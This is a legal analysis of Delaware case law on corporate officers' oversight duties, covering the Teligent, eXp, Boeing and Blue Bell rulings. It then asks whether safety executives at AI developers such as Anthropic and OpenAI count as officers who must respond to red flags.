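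Neither the slides nor the minutes of that meeting mention the inspection. Board minutes first record a discussion of the FDA more than a year later, in November 2017, when Grenfell-Gardner told the directors about a second inspection and said he expected no harm to future approvals of drugs from the plant.

A more charitable reading of the emails is that Richardson meant they should tell the directors in person, and the defendants argued that the emails showed management had done so. McCormick could not accept that reading on a motion to dismiss.

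Emails from 2019 look worse for the chief executive. Grenfell-Gardner wanted a drug-mixing area closed before the next FDA inspection, and wrote that he would almost prefer to "drywall it off". The plant manager replied that they did not have "enough lipstick for that pig". A month later, the vice president of quality asked Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson to buy employees a pocket guide to the FDA's manufacturing rules, because some of them had never seen the rules. In the same exchange, a training manager wrote that managers had rebuffed her requests for thorough training. McCormick recounted these emails as background, but her ruling on the two officers did not depend on them.

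She held that the administrator had stated at least a red-flags claim against both men, who had allegedly known about the FDA's findings and not reported them to the board. Because Grenfell-Gardner was also a director, the administrator had to identify things he had done as an officer, and preparing the board's slides as chief executive is plainly one.

McCormick dismissed the red-flags claim against the directors. They heard about the FDA only when managers chose to tell them, and in the managers' words, so it was hard to infer that they had recognised a red flag and ignored it. The claim that they had never set up a reporting system survived, since a board that leaves reporting to management's discretion has not made the effort the law requires. The managers' silence therefore helped the directors against the red-flags claim, but it exposed the officers to that claim.

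The evidence was also uneven, because the administrator had managers' emails but not the directors' own communications. A court has to work out what a director knew from minutes, presentations and public filings, but for an officer it may have a written record of the decision to keep quiet.

Laster had said that an officer who sees a red flag must either deal with it or report it upward. Teligent tried to deal with its problems by hiring one consultant in 2016 to revise its procedures and run a mock inspection, a second in 2017 to help set up a laboratory, and a third after the formal warning. According to the complaint, the violations still got worse each year. McCormick did not discuss whether hiring consultants could satisfy the officers' duty, so it is unclear whether an honest attempt to fix a problem excuses an officer from telling the board. Such an attempt would probably help at trial,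 because it is evidence of good faith. But the ruling suggests that an officer who works on a serious violation for years without telling the board takes a considerable risk.

#### The finance chief

Damian Finio, the chief financial officer, won dismissal. McCormick reasoned that compliance with FDA rules is not normally a financial risk, even though failing to comply can be very expensive. The administrator tacitly accepted this. He alleged that Finio had hidden the cost of the second consultant, Validant, but did not blame him for the board's ignorance of the FDA's findings.

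Finio had told the directors to expect to spend about $1 million on a first round of work and perhaps another $1 million after it. By late 2019 the company had spent an estimated $3.3 million, and it then paid $445,000 to settle a dispute over unpaid invoices. McCormick could not see what harm Finio had caused by not telling the directors about these costs. The administrator did not allege that the figures would have alerted the directors to the violations, or that Finio should have set up a system for reporting them.

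An April 2018 email looked more promising for the administrator. In it, Finio's predecessor sent him a broader draft charter for the board's audit committee, which then covered financial reporting rules but not FDA rules. She suggested that Teligent consider the draft, and Finio did nothing. McCormick described the email but did not discuss it when she ruled on Finio. If the administrator had argued that Finio's area included the committee's charter, McCormick would have had to decide whether ignoring a suggestion for better oversight can amount to bad faith, though one ignored email would be weak evidence of it.

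#### The care claim

As a fallback, the administrator also alleged that the three officers had breached their duty of care through gross negligence. McCormick dismissed that claim because it concerned failures of oversight, whatever its label, and officers "cannot face Caremark liability for gross negligence". This makes it harder for a company to avoid proving bad faith by calling an officer's silence careless. Officers can still breach their duty of care through other conduct, such as a reckless decision to launch a product.

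McCormick added in a footnote that the result would be the same even if oversight claims against officers did not require bad faith, or if the care claim was about something other than oversight. Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson could have been recklessly indifferent, but Finio could not, so the lower standard would not have changed who stayed in the case. It could still matter at trial, where a judge might find that an officer was reckless but did not knowingly neglect a duty.

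#### August 2026

In June 2026, Richardson and the four remaining directors and officers asked for permission to seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are beyond dispute. They argued that the administrator's own documents showed they had not utterly failed to set up a reporting system, and that he had brought some of his claims too late.

In *Alfred T. Giuliano as Plan Administrator for VJGJ, Inc. v. Jason Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) let them pursue only the argument about time. The other issues depended on disputed facts, and she wrote that she was "far from convinced" that those issues did not need a trial. She also quoted the rule that summary judgment is ordinarily unsuitable when someone's motive or intention is at issue.

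That rule matters to officers because bad faith depends on state of mind, so an officer who loses a motion to dismiss may have no later chance to win on the merits without a trial. Deadlines are an exception because a judge can often apply them without deciding what anyone was thinking. The letter contains no finding that any defendant acted in bad faith.

### eXp: a cover-up claim and an uncontested one

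The next ruling concerned eXp World Holdings, which provides real estate services through a network of agents. An agent who recruits others becomes their sponsor and earns a share of the money they bring in, as do sponsors further up the chain. A Los Angeles pension fund that owned eXp stock alleged that two prominent agents, Michael Bjorkman and David Golden, drugged and raped other agents at company events for years. Glenn Sanford, eXp's founder, chief executive and chairman, was above both men in the chain and earned money from their work. The fund did not accuse any of the defendants of taking part in the assaults.

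The fund alleged that Sanford protected that income. In September 2020 eXp ended Bjorkman's contract but kept paying him a share of revenue. Another top agent had threatened to leave with about a fifth of the company's agents if eXp dismissed both men, and Sanford allegedly agreed to keep Golden. In October an agent sent three executives an eleven-page memorandum describing the assaults, which Sanford allegedly read and did nothing about. When a director later pressed for an outside investigation, Sanford allegedly told her that the story would stay in the newspapers for three to five days. The company then dropped plans to renominate her.

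McCormick (2026), in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*, refused to dismiss most of the suit. Four counts covered six people, and only two of the counts were against people as officers:

- **Sanford**, as director and officer. This claim survived because he had allegedly covered up the assaults, kept information from the board and retaliated against the director who spoke up. McCormick treated it as active disloyalty and not as a failure of oversight.
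- **James Bramble**, the chief legal counsel, as an officer. This claim survived without a ruling on its merits. He had joined the other defendants in arguing that the board should decide whether to sue, but had not asked McCormick to find that the fund had failed to state a claim against him.

The fund accused Bramble of failing to set up a reporting system and of ignoring red flags. He sat on the management committee that approved Bjorkman's continuing payments. In November 2020, when the head of the board's audit committee asked whether anyone knew of material allegations of discrimination, Bramble and Sanford said they did not. McCormick did not analyse whether these facts showed that Bramble acted in bad faith.

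The law firm summary Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* (2026) describes the decision as covering senior officers' failure to respond to red flags. That goes further than the opinion. The oversight claim McCormick analysed and upheld was against four people as directors. One of them, Jason Gesing, was also chief executive of eXp's main subsidiary and received the memorandum, but the fund sued him as a director and as one of the stockholders who together controlled the company. (McCormick dismissed the claim against the controlling stockholders because she found no basis in Delaware law for a controller's duty of oversight.)

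The claim against Bramble went forward because three of the six directors could not fairly consider suing him, and half the board was enough. Sanford conceded that he was one of the three. A second director earned two-thirds of her income from eXp, and Sanford had the power to end her contract. A third faced a substantial likelihood of liability himself.

#### Why the kind of claim matters

An oversight claim against an officer usually covers only the officer's own area of responsibility. A cover-up claim is based on something the officer did. McCormick noted that in other cases of active disloyalty, such as theft or insider trading, courts do not ask whether the defendant was in charge of that part of the business. Her reasoning implies that an officer who knowingly hides serious wrongdoing could be liable even when dealing with it was someone else's job. This made no practical difference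 in Sanford's case, because a chief executive is responsible for the whole company.

The opinion also makes it easier to judge when a response to a red flag is too weak. The eXp directors pointed to Bjorkman's dismissal, an internal investigation and Golden's suspension. But the company had kept paying Bjorkman, and it had used insiders to investigate, against the advice of its outside lawyers. It suspended Golden only the day after victims sued, and days after he had secured his long-term share of revenue. McCormick inferred that these steps might have been for show, and contrasted them with the McDonald's board's real effort to respond. The same reasoning should apply to officers.

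#### The disagreement over harassment

Six weeks before the eXp ruling, another Court of Chancery judge dismissed a claim against Christopher Lundgren, a director and officer of Credit Glory. A New York court had held the company liable for about $1.6 million because of his treatment of employees, and a co-founder sued to make him repay the money. The judge held that harassment of this kind is a matter for employment law and cannot support a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, and worried that allowing such claims would turn company law into a "general morality code".

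McCormick disagreed at length. She regarded staff as a resource of the company, like its money or equipment, which a disloyal officer can misuse. A derivative suit moves the company's loss to the person who caused it and does not pay victims a second time. She also thought a flood of claims was unlikely, because the demand requirement and the economics of lawyers' fees discourage suits over minor misconduct.

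The D&O Diary's *Del Court Board Failed to Respond to Sexual Misconduct Red Flags* (2026) described McCormick's opinion as written "in obvious anticipation of Supreme Court review". McCormick acknowledged that the two decisions might amount to a split, and wrote that appeals exist to resolve such differences. But the disagreement is about whether an officer's own harassment is disloyal to the company. The Credit Glory plaintiff did not bring an oversight claim, and the judge in that case distinguished Fairhurst on the ground that a senior officer of McDonald's had been responsible for keeping its workplace safe. An appeal on this point could therefore leave officers' duty of oversight unchanged.

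### Boeing: thirteen officers and no ruling on their conduct

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair nearby rivets and never put them back. Ohio and Oklahoma pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers. The funds argued that dozens of reports had warned of problems such as inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, debris left in aircraft and poor records.

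Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the whole case on 13 August 2026. She dealt with the second count, an oversight claim against thirteen officers, in a few lines. The plaintiff funds had failed to show that most of the directors were likely to be liable, so the board could decide whether to sue the officers. The funds had written in their brief that there was "no daylight" between the directors' failures and the officers'. Once the case against the directors failed, the funds had no separate argument for continuing the case against the officers.

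The same thing happened to Fairhurst in March 2023, except that the judge in his case had already ruled that the claim itself was sound. Zurn never said whether any Boeing officer had acted in bad faith. According to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), whose firm defended Boeing, she dismissed the suit with prejudice, which normally stops the same plaintiffs from bringing it again. Under her reasoning, Boeing's board can still sue an officer itself.

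The opinion still matters for officers because they are held to the same standard as directors, and Zurn was strict about what counts as a red flag. She required a warning clear enough to show that the company was breaking the law or otherwise heading for serious harm. A red flag also has to resemble the harm that follows. Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as hiring in a difficult market, and others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. She called most of the warnings yellow flags at best, and thought that treating every report as a red flag would punish a board for being well informed.

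She also cited reports in which managers told the board that employees were sometimes marking unfinished manufacturing steps as complete. The managers described new training, simpler instructions and a study of the causes, then reported a year later that these efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a risk that managers were working on, not a sign that the directors had to step in.

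Those reports would probably also have helped the officers who wrote them, because a claim of conscious silence is weak against an officer who has disclosed a problem and what is being done about it. Boeing had overhauled its reporting after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 and stockholders won a $237.5 million settlement. A chief aerospace safety officer briefed the board twice a year, and the board's safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

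Individual complaints might be different. The funds described several cases of alleged retaliation against whistleblowers and quality inspectors. Zurn left them out of her analysis because the funds did not allege that the board knew of them. A manager who received such a complaint and suppressed it could not claim to have been unaware of it. The court did not decide whether any Boeing manager had done so.

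Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, presented the ruling as good news for both groups. That is a fair reading for directors. The demanding definition of a red flag also helps officers, but no court has applied it to a warning that reached an officer and went no further. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) concluded that liability is rare when a company has a monitoring system suited to its main legal obligations and risks, and documents its responses.

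### Trials and appeals

All of these rulings were made before trial, a stage that oversight claims seldom reach. In July 2025 a trial began over Meta's handling of users' data, with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg among the defendants. The parties settled on the second day, so the judge made no findings about either of them.

The first trial to finish concerned Blue Bell, the ice cream company whose listeria outbreak killed three people in 2015 and led to *Marchand v. Barnhill*. It opened on 24 February 2026 before Vice Chancellor Cook and ended in late March. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 opinion in *Marchand*, the officers accused of disregarding contamination were Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations.

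According to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026), the stockholder argued that the officers had failed to run safe operations and disregarded the risk of contamination, while the directors had failed to set up a system for overseeing food safety. The case began in 2017, years before the McDonald's ruling, and the stockholder did not need that ruling to accuse the officers of breaching their duties of care and loyalty.

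Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports from the plants. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports that he also described twice-weekly staff and production meetings and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes. This is evidence of a working system, but it also tends to show that he would have seen any warnings in the inspection reports. Cook pursued that point. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026) reports that he focused on the US Army's complaints about sanitation in the plants and pressed the leaders on what they knew about the danger, when they knew it and what they did.

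A week after the trial closed, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very likely win, although their testimony about the reporting system had drawn skepticism from the court. Officers who received sanitation complaints as part of their jobs would find it harder than the directors to say that nobody had told them.

The officers' duty of oversight rests on less precedent than its frequent repetition suggests. Will applied "the McDonald's framework" because Segway had relied on it. In the Teligent case, McCormick stated the duty as settled law on the authority of Laster's opinion. None of the four later rulings cites a decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to an officer. The rule is likely to survive an appeal because the Supreme Court said in *Gantler* that officers and directors owe the same duties.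 The standard of liability is less secure, as McCormick's footnote about recklessness suggests. Zurn had joined the Supreme Court by the time she decided the Boeing case, but she was sitting as a trial judge, so her opinion does not bind that court.

### What separated the claims

Where a judge examined an officer's conduct and let the claim proceed, the officer had allegedly kept something serious from the directors. This was true of Fairhurst, of Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson, and of Sanford. Withholding information was not enough by itself, since Cai and Finio allegedly did so too, but the information they withheld was ordinary financial news.

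| Case | Officer and area | Alleged warning | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, January to March 2023 | David Fairhurst, human resources | Harassment complaints and a walkout in over thirty cities | Claim held sound, then dismissed | More than two years of alleged inaction in his own area; later, an impartial board |
| Segway, December 2023 | Judy Cai, president with charge of finance | Falling sales and rising receivables | Dismissed | No evidence of illegality or bad faith |
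| Teligent, September 2025 | Jason Grenfell-Gardner, chief executive | FDA findings of possible violations | Survived | He allegedly knew and did not tell the board |
| Teligent, September 2025 | Stephen Richardson, chief scientific officer | The same FDA findings | Survived | He allegedly knew and advised against putting the inspection in the slides |
| Teligent, September 2025 | Damian Finio, finance | A consultant's rising cost | Dismissed | FDA compliance was outside his area, and no harm followed from his silence on cost |
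| eXp, January 2026 | Glenn Sanford, chief executive | Reports of drugging and rape | Survived | An alleged cover-up and retaliation, which is active disloyalty |
| eXp, January 2026 | James Bramble, chief legal counsel | Reports of drugging and rape | Survived | He did not contest the merits, and half the board could not fairly consider suing him |
| Boeing, August 2026 | Thirteen officers, various areas | Reports of manufacturing problems | Dismissed | An impartial board; the judge did not examine the officers' conduct |

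## 2023 to 2026: AI developers create safety posts, and whether their holders are officers

None of the cases so far depended on whether the defendant was an officer. A suit against an AI developer's head of safety might, because most of these posts date from 2023 or later and company law has not settled how to classify them. The word "officer" in a title is weak evidence. Who appointed the holder and what the holder can decide matter more.

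### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy and promised in it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, traces that promise through the versions up to 2.2. Anthropic kept the post when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026.

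Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, makes the officer responsible for carrying it out. The duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, checking major contracts against the policy, and ensuring that the work has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and handles staff reports that the company has breached it. Handling these reports could matter in an oversight claim, because a person whose job is to receive them cannot easily claim not to have known about them.

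Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

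The natural reading of the policy is that the officer can block a release by withholding approval. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not specify who appoints or removes the officer. The veto would be much weaker if the chief executive, who also has a vote, could replace the officer. Anthropic also describes the framework as voluntary, and the board can amend it after consulting the trust.

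Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. On paper, the officer's approval is part of such decisions. But an essay by the chief executive is poor evidence of who made this one, so the example leaves the balance between the two unclear.

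The policy does not set a reporting line either. Staff can report suspected breaches to a choice of people, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO". That wording suggests that some executives report to the officer, which would make the post senior. If a complaint is about the officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member. In February 2026 Anthropic widened these channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

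Both people known to have held Anthropic's safety post were co-founders with other senior jobs. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, does not include Kaplan in its October 2026 list of directors, so any duty of oversight he had would have to come from being an officer.

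Kaplan is not a typical subordinate, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes a founders' company that will hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, with the seven co-founders, including Kaplan, as its initial members.

### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides safety work among more people and gives none of them a veto. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from December 2023, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development.

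A head of preparedness has led the technical side of the framework. When OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, the role covered the framework's "technical strategy and execution", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The post sat inside the Safety Systems organisation, which has its own head, so at least one manager stood between the head of preparedness and the chief executive.

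The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and its board's safety and security committee can overrule that decision and halt a release under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025.

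The holders of these posts have changed often. In 2025 one head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post and began an internship on a healthcare team at OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a spokesperson said the company had recently placed all safety governance under the advisory group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up the preparedness team and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. On either account, Jain is now a more obvious target for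 an oversight claim than any of the three research leaders, because warnings from all three areas should reach her.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under AI laws in California and the European Union. It mentions the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems mainly as people who may propose updates. Responsibility for compliance rests with two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. This makes sense for a regulator, which will pursue the company, but it is less helpful to anyone trying to establish whose area of responsibility included a particular danger.

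### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees for safety oversight. In 2025 it described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg, which analyses the risks of very advanced AI and recommends precautions. A Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired with Helen King, reviewed projects. Under the 2025 version of the laboratory's safety framework, such councils approve the plan for dealing with a model that approaches a dangerous threshold. The power to approve plans goes beyond giving advice, but a group holds it, so a plaintiff would have to show what each member knew and did.

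Natasha Crampton has been Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer for several years. Her office sets internal rules and works under Brad Smith, the company's president. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework for its most capable models, high-risk cases go with a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who make the final decision. An officer who delegates that decision still has to consider whether warnings will reach them.

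Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team approves a model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards, and no single safety executive is named. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its 2025 framework to make particular staff "risk owners" for particular dangers. Its best-known safety figure has been Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser who runs the Center for AI Safety.

### What makes someone an officer

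Delaware's company statute largely lets each company decide who its officers are. Under section 142 of the General Corporation Law, the bylaws or a board resolution set officers' titles and duties, and the bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses them. A person whom the board elected to a named office is therefore an officer. Many bylaws also let the chief executive appoint junior officers, and in those cases it is hard to tell who is an officer.

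A dispute at Goldman Sachs shows how hard it can be to tell whether a job title makes someone an officer. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank, faced prosecution for copying its trading code and asked it to pay his legal bills, as its bylaws required it to do for officers. He was a vice president, as were thousands of his colleagues. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the word "officer" in the bylaws was ambiguous, and in 2016 Vice Chancellor Laster, who later decided the McDonald's case, ruled against Aleynikov after a trial. The case concerned a right to legal fees, not a fiduciary duty, but it is similarly unclear whether a title such as "head of preparedness" makes its holder an officer.

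A second definition appears in title 10 of the Delaware Code, section 3114(b), the provision that since 2004 has let Delaware courts hear claims against officers who live elsewhere. It covers "an officer of the corporation who" meets one of three conditions:

- The person was president, chief executive, chief operating officer, chief financial officer, chief legal officer, controller, treasurer or chief accounting officer during the conduct in dispute.
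- The company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) identified the person as one of its "most highly compensated executive officers" at that time.
- The person agreed in writing with the company "to be identified as an officer for purposes of this section".

The list includes no safety title. Safety executives may still owe a duty, because the definition applies only to that section and selects from people who are already officers. The list also omits the titles held by Fairhurst, a chief people officer, and Richardson, a chief scientific officer who remained a defendant in the Teligent case because of his silence about inspections.

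A safety executive who lives in California and is not on the list can argue that a Delaware court cannot hear the case, so a plaintiff may have to sue in California or find another basis for jurisdiction. The exculpation statute uses the same definition of officer, so a charter can protect only listed officers from paying stockholders for careless conduct, and only in the limited class of suits where that protection applies. This hardly matters for oversight claims, since exculpation never covers bad faith.

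SEC rules use a broader test, under which an "executive officer" includes a vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, and anyone else who performs a policy-making function for the company, whatever their title. Someone who approves deployments and interprets the company's main safety policy fits that description quite well. A safety executive whom a company lists as an executive officer would struggle to persuade a Delaware judge that the post was clerical. But the second condition in section 3114(b) is narrower than the SEC's test, because it requires the filings to identify the person because of their pay.

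The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus names two executives, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* gives pay figures for both and for the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. All three are on the Delaware list by title alone. Because Anthropic did not file as a smaller or emerging company, SEC rules require pay details for the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three best-paid other executive officers. Daniela Amodei's $16.4 million in 2025 very probably puts her in one of those three places, so a chief science officer would need one of the other two to meet the pay condition. Otherwise a plaintiff would have to rely on a written consent.

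Going public makes such evidence easier to find. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. A listed company must identify its executive officers in its filings, and its senior officers must report their trades in its shares. Until someone sues, a private company can leave open whether its safety executive is an officer.

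### Which state's law applies

Courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about what directors and officers owe the company, a rule called the internal affairs doctrine. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco but is incorporated in Delaware, so a California judge hearing a claim that one of its officers ignored a red flag would look to Delaware law, including the McDonald's opinion.

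The rule has limits. Alexander Lidow, the chief executive of a Delaware company based in California, claimed the company had forced him out for complaining about illegal conduct. In 2012 a California appeals court held that California law governed his claim, because the state has an interest in protecting people who report crimes. A safety executive in San Francisco may thus owe duties under Delaware law and be protected by California law from retaliation for carrying them out.

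Four of the six developers belong to groups headed by a Delaware company. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's main company since its reorganisation in October 2025, are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations as of their annual reports for 2025.

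Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and courts there can follow the McDonald's decision but do not have to. Washington's corporation statute is based on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states use. Since 2005 the template has required officers to tell a superior or the board about material information and probable violations of law, so a Washington court would have support for a similar rule even without the Delaware decision.

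xAI, a Nevada corporation, became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX had moved its own incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and both Nevada and Texas have company laws that are friendlier to managers.

A safety executive may be an officer of one company in a corporate group and not of another. Google DeepMind operates in Britain through DeepMind Technologies Limited, an English company, and English law governs its directors' duties. An Alphabet stockholder who wanted to sue Legg under Delaware law would have to argue that he was an officer of Alphabet, or find a way to enforce the subsidiary's rights.

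OpenAI OpCo LLC is a harder case because it is a limited liability company, and Delaware allows the agreement that governs such a company to reduce or remove the fiduciary duties of those who run it. A much narrower contractual obligation of good faith and fair dealing remains. If a safety executive's only post is in the LLC and its agreement removes those duties, the reasoning in the McDonald's case would hardly apply. An executive whom the board of OpenAI Group PBC appointed as an officer would owe the full duties. These agreements are usually private, so a plaintiff might not learn which position applies until well into a case.

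### What other employees owe

A head of preparedness who is not an officer is still the company's agent. Agents must act loyally within the scope of their work and follow lawful instructions. They also owe a duty to inform, on which Laster based part of his McDonald's ruling. A researcher of any rank who found that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold and hid the result would breach that duty.

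An employee's duty covers less than an officer's. An ordinary employee is not expected to set up a company reporting system unless that is the job, and telling a manager about a problem is normally enough. Tower Air's director of safety had done that, and the trustee sued the officers instead.

Employees who are not officers are in one respect more exposed to liability, because as agents they can in principle owe damages for ordinary negligence. Directors and officers breach the oversight duty only if they act in bad faith. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, an employee guilty of "a culpable degree of negligence" is liable by statute to the employer for the resulting damage. The law of the state of incorporation would probably not displace this statute, since the internal affairs doctrine concerns directors, officers and stockholders, not other employees.

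This exposure is mostly theoretical. Employers seldom sue their own staff for mistakes, and an employee could pay only a tiny fraction of the losses from a serious AI accident. A company that sued a safety researcher for a missed warning would also discourage others from writing warnings down.

### Which posts qualify

| Developer | Company and state | Safety post | Power over a release | Officer? |
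|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, Delaware | Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves jointly with the chief executive | Clearly, while a chief science officer holds it; otherwise arguable |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, Delaware, with an operating LLC | Head of safety | Advises | Arguable |
| OpenAI | The same | Head of preparedness | Advises | Probably not |
| OpenAI | The same | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Probably not, unless the chair also holds a senior office |
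| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Delaware, with an English subsidiary | Leaders of the safety councils | Councils approve safety plans | Arguable at the laboratory; probably not at Alphabet |
| Microsoft | Microsoft, Washington | Chief responsible AI officer | Advises the executive officers who decide | Arguable |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Delaware | No single post | A leadership team decides | Probably the senior members of that team |
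| xAI | Nevada, within SpaceX, Texas | Risk owners and an outside adviser | None evident | Probably not |

Anthropic's post is the strongest case because its written duties look like an officer's. The holder decides with the chief executive, reports the decision to the board and checks major contracts against the policy. But the case that Kaplan is an officer would rest mainly on his other title. If Anthropic gave the job to a "designated member of staff", as the policy allows, without a board appointment, that person could argue that their approval was one step in an internal process and that the chief executive was the officer responsible. The list of duties would make that argument hard to sustain, though not hopeless.

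Whether OpenAI's head of safety is an officer is arguable for a different reason. The role meets the SEC's test because it runs a principal function of the company, but its holder cannot stop a release. An officer can owe a duty of oversight without having authority to decide. Fairhurst could not have rewritten the rules for every McDonald's restaurant alone, and Laster thought that reporting upward is often all an officer can do. An adviser can still run a system for finding dangers and conceal the results. If a court accepts that the head of safety is an officer, the lack of a veto will limit what the duty requires without removing it.

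In every company, the people who most clearly count as officers rank above the safety posts. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic make or share the final decisions under their companies' frameworks, both hold a title on Delaware's list, and their area of responsibility is the whole company.

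## 2025 and 2026: which warnings about an AI system would count in court

If a court accepts that an AI developer's head of safety is an officer, that person has to respond to red flags. In the decided cases, someone had already accused the company of breaking a rule. Fairhurst allegedly knew of harassment complaints, and Teligent's managers had letters from the FDA. A safety executive is more likely to see a test result suggesting that a new model could help someone attack a power grid. The model has hurt nobody, and no general law forbids a company to build it.

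Courts have not settled whether such a result is a red flag. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In cases on other subjects, judges have defined a red flag in two ways, one based on harm to the company and the other on illegality.

### Evidence of harm

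The broader definition comes from the McDonald's case. In January 2023 Laster wrote that Fairhurst could not consciously ignore red flags "indicating that the corporation was going to suffer harm". In March he repeated this for both directors and officers, and added that "a red flag can come out of the blue". The law firm Mayer Brown took this to mean that a board must act on impending harm from any risk or source.

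The argument for this definition starts with loyalty. An officer who knows the company is about to suffer serious damage and deliberately does nothing is not serving the company. It makes little difference to stockholders whether the damage comes from a crime or from something lawful. Allen's opinion in *Caremark* also supports the definition, because the reporting systems he described were to cover the company's "business performance" as well as its compliance with law.

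Agency law provides a further argument that applies to officers but not directors. Officers are agents of the corporation, and an agent must tell the principal what the principal would want to know. A board would surely want to know that the company's newest model can break into well-defended networks, whether or not any law forbids that.

However, the McDonald's case did not test the broader definition. Sexual harassment at work is illegal under federal law, so the complaints and strikes were evidence of illegality as well as harm, and Laster's statements about harm went further than he needed to decide the case. In the March opinion, he also quoted an older formula that requires the plaintiff to show that the board knew of "evidence of corporate misconduct".

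### Evidence of illegality

When Will asked for evidence of illegality in the Segway case, she quoted *South v. Baker*, a 2012 decision about accidents at a silver mine. Laster wrote that decision too, so the disagreement is partly between two of his opinions.

Will stated the narrower definition most fully on 30 March 2026, in a case about B. Riley Financial. The investment bank had put $216.5 million of equity into a deal to take Franchise Group private. Brian Kahn, who ran Franchise Group, was a friend of the bank's founder. Months later prosecutors exposed a fraud at an asset manager with ties to Kahn, and press reports described him as a co-conspirator. Franchise Group went bankrupt, and the bank wrote off about $490 million. A stockholder argued that the bank's directors had ignored warnings about Kahn and Franchise Group's falling profits.

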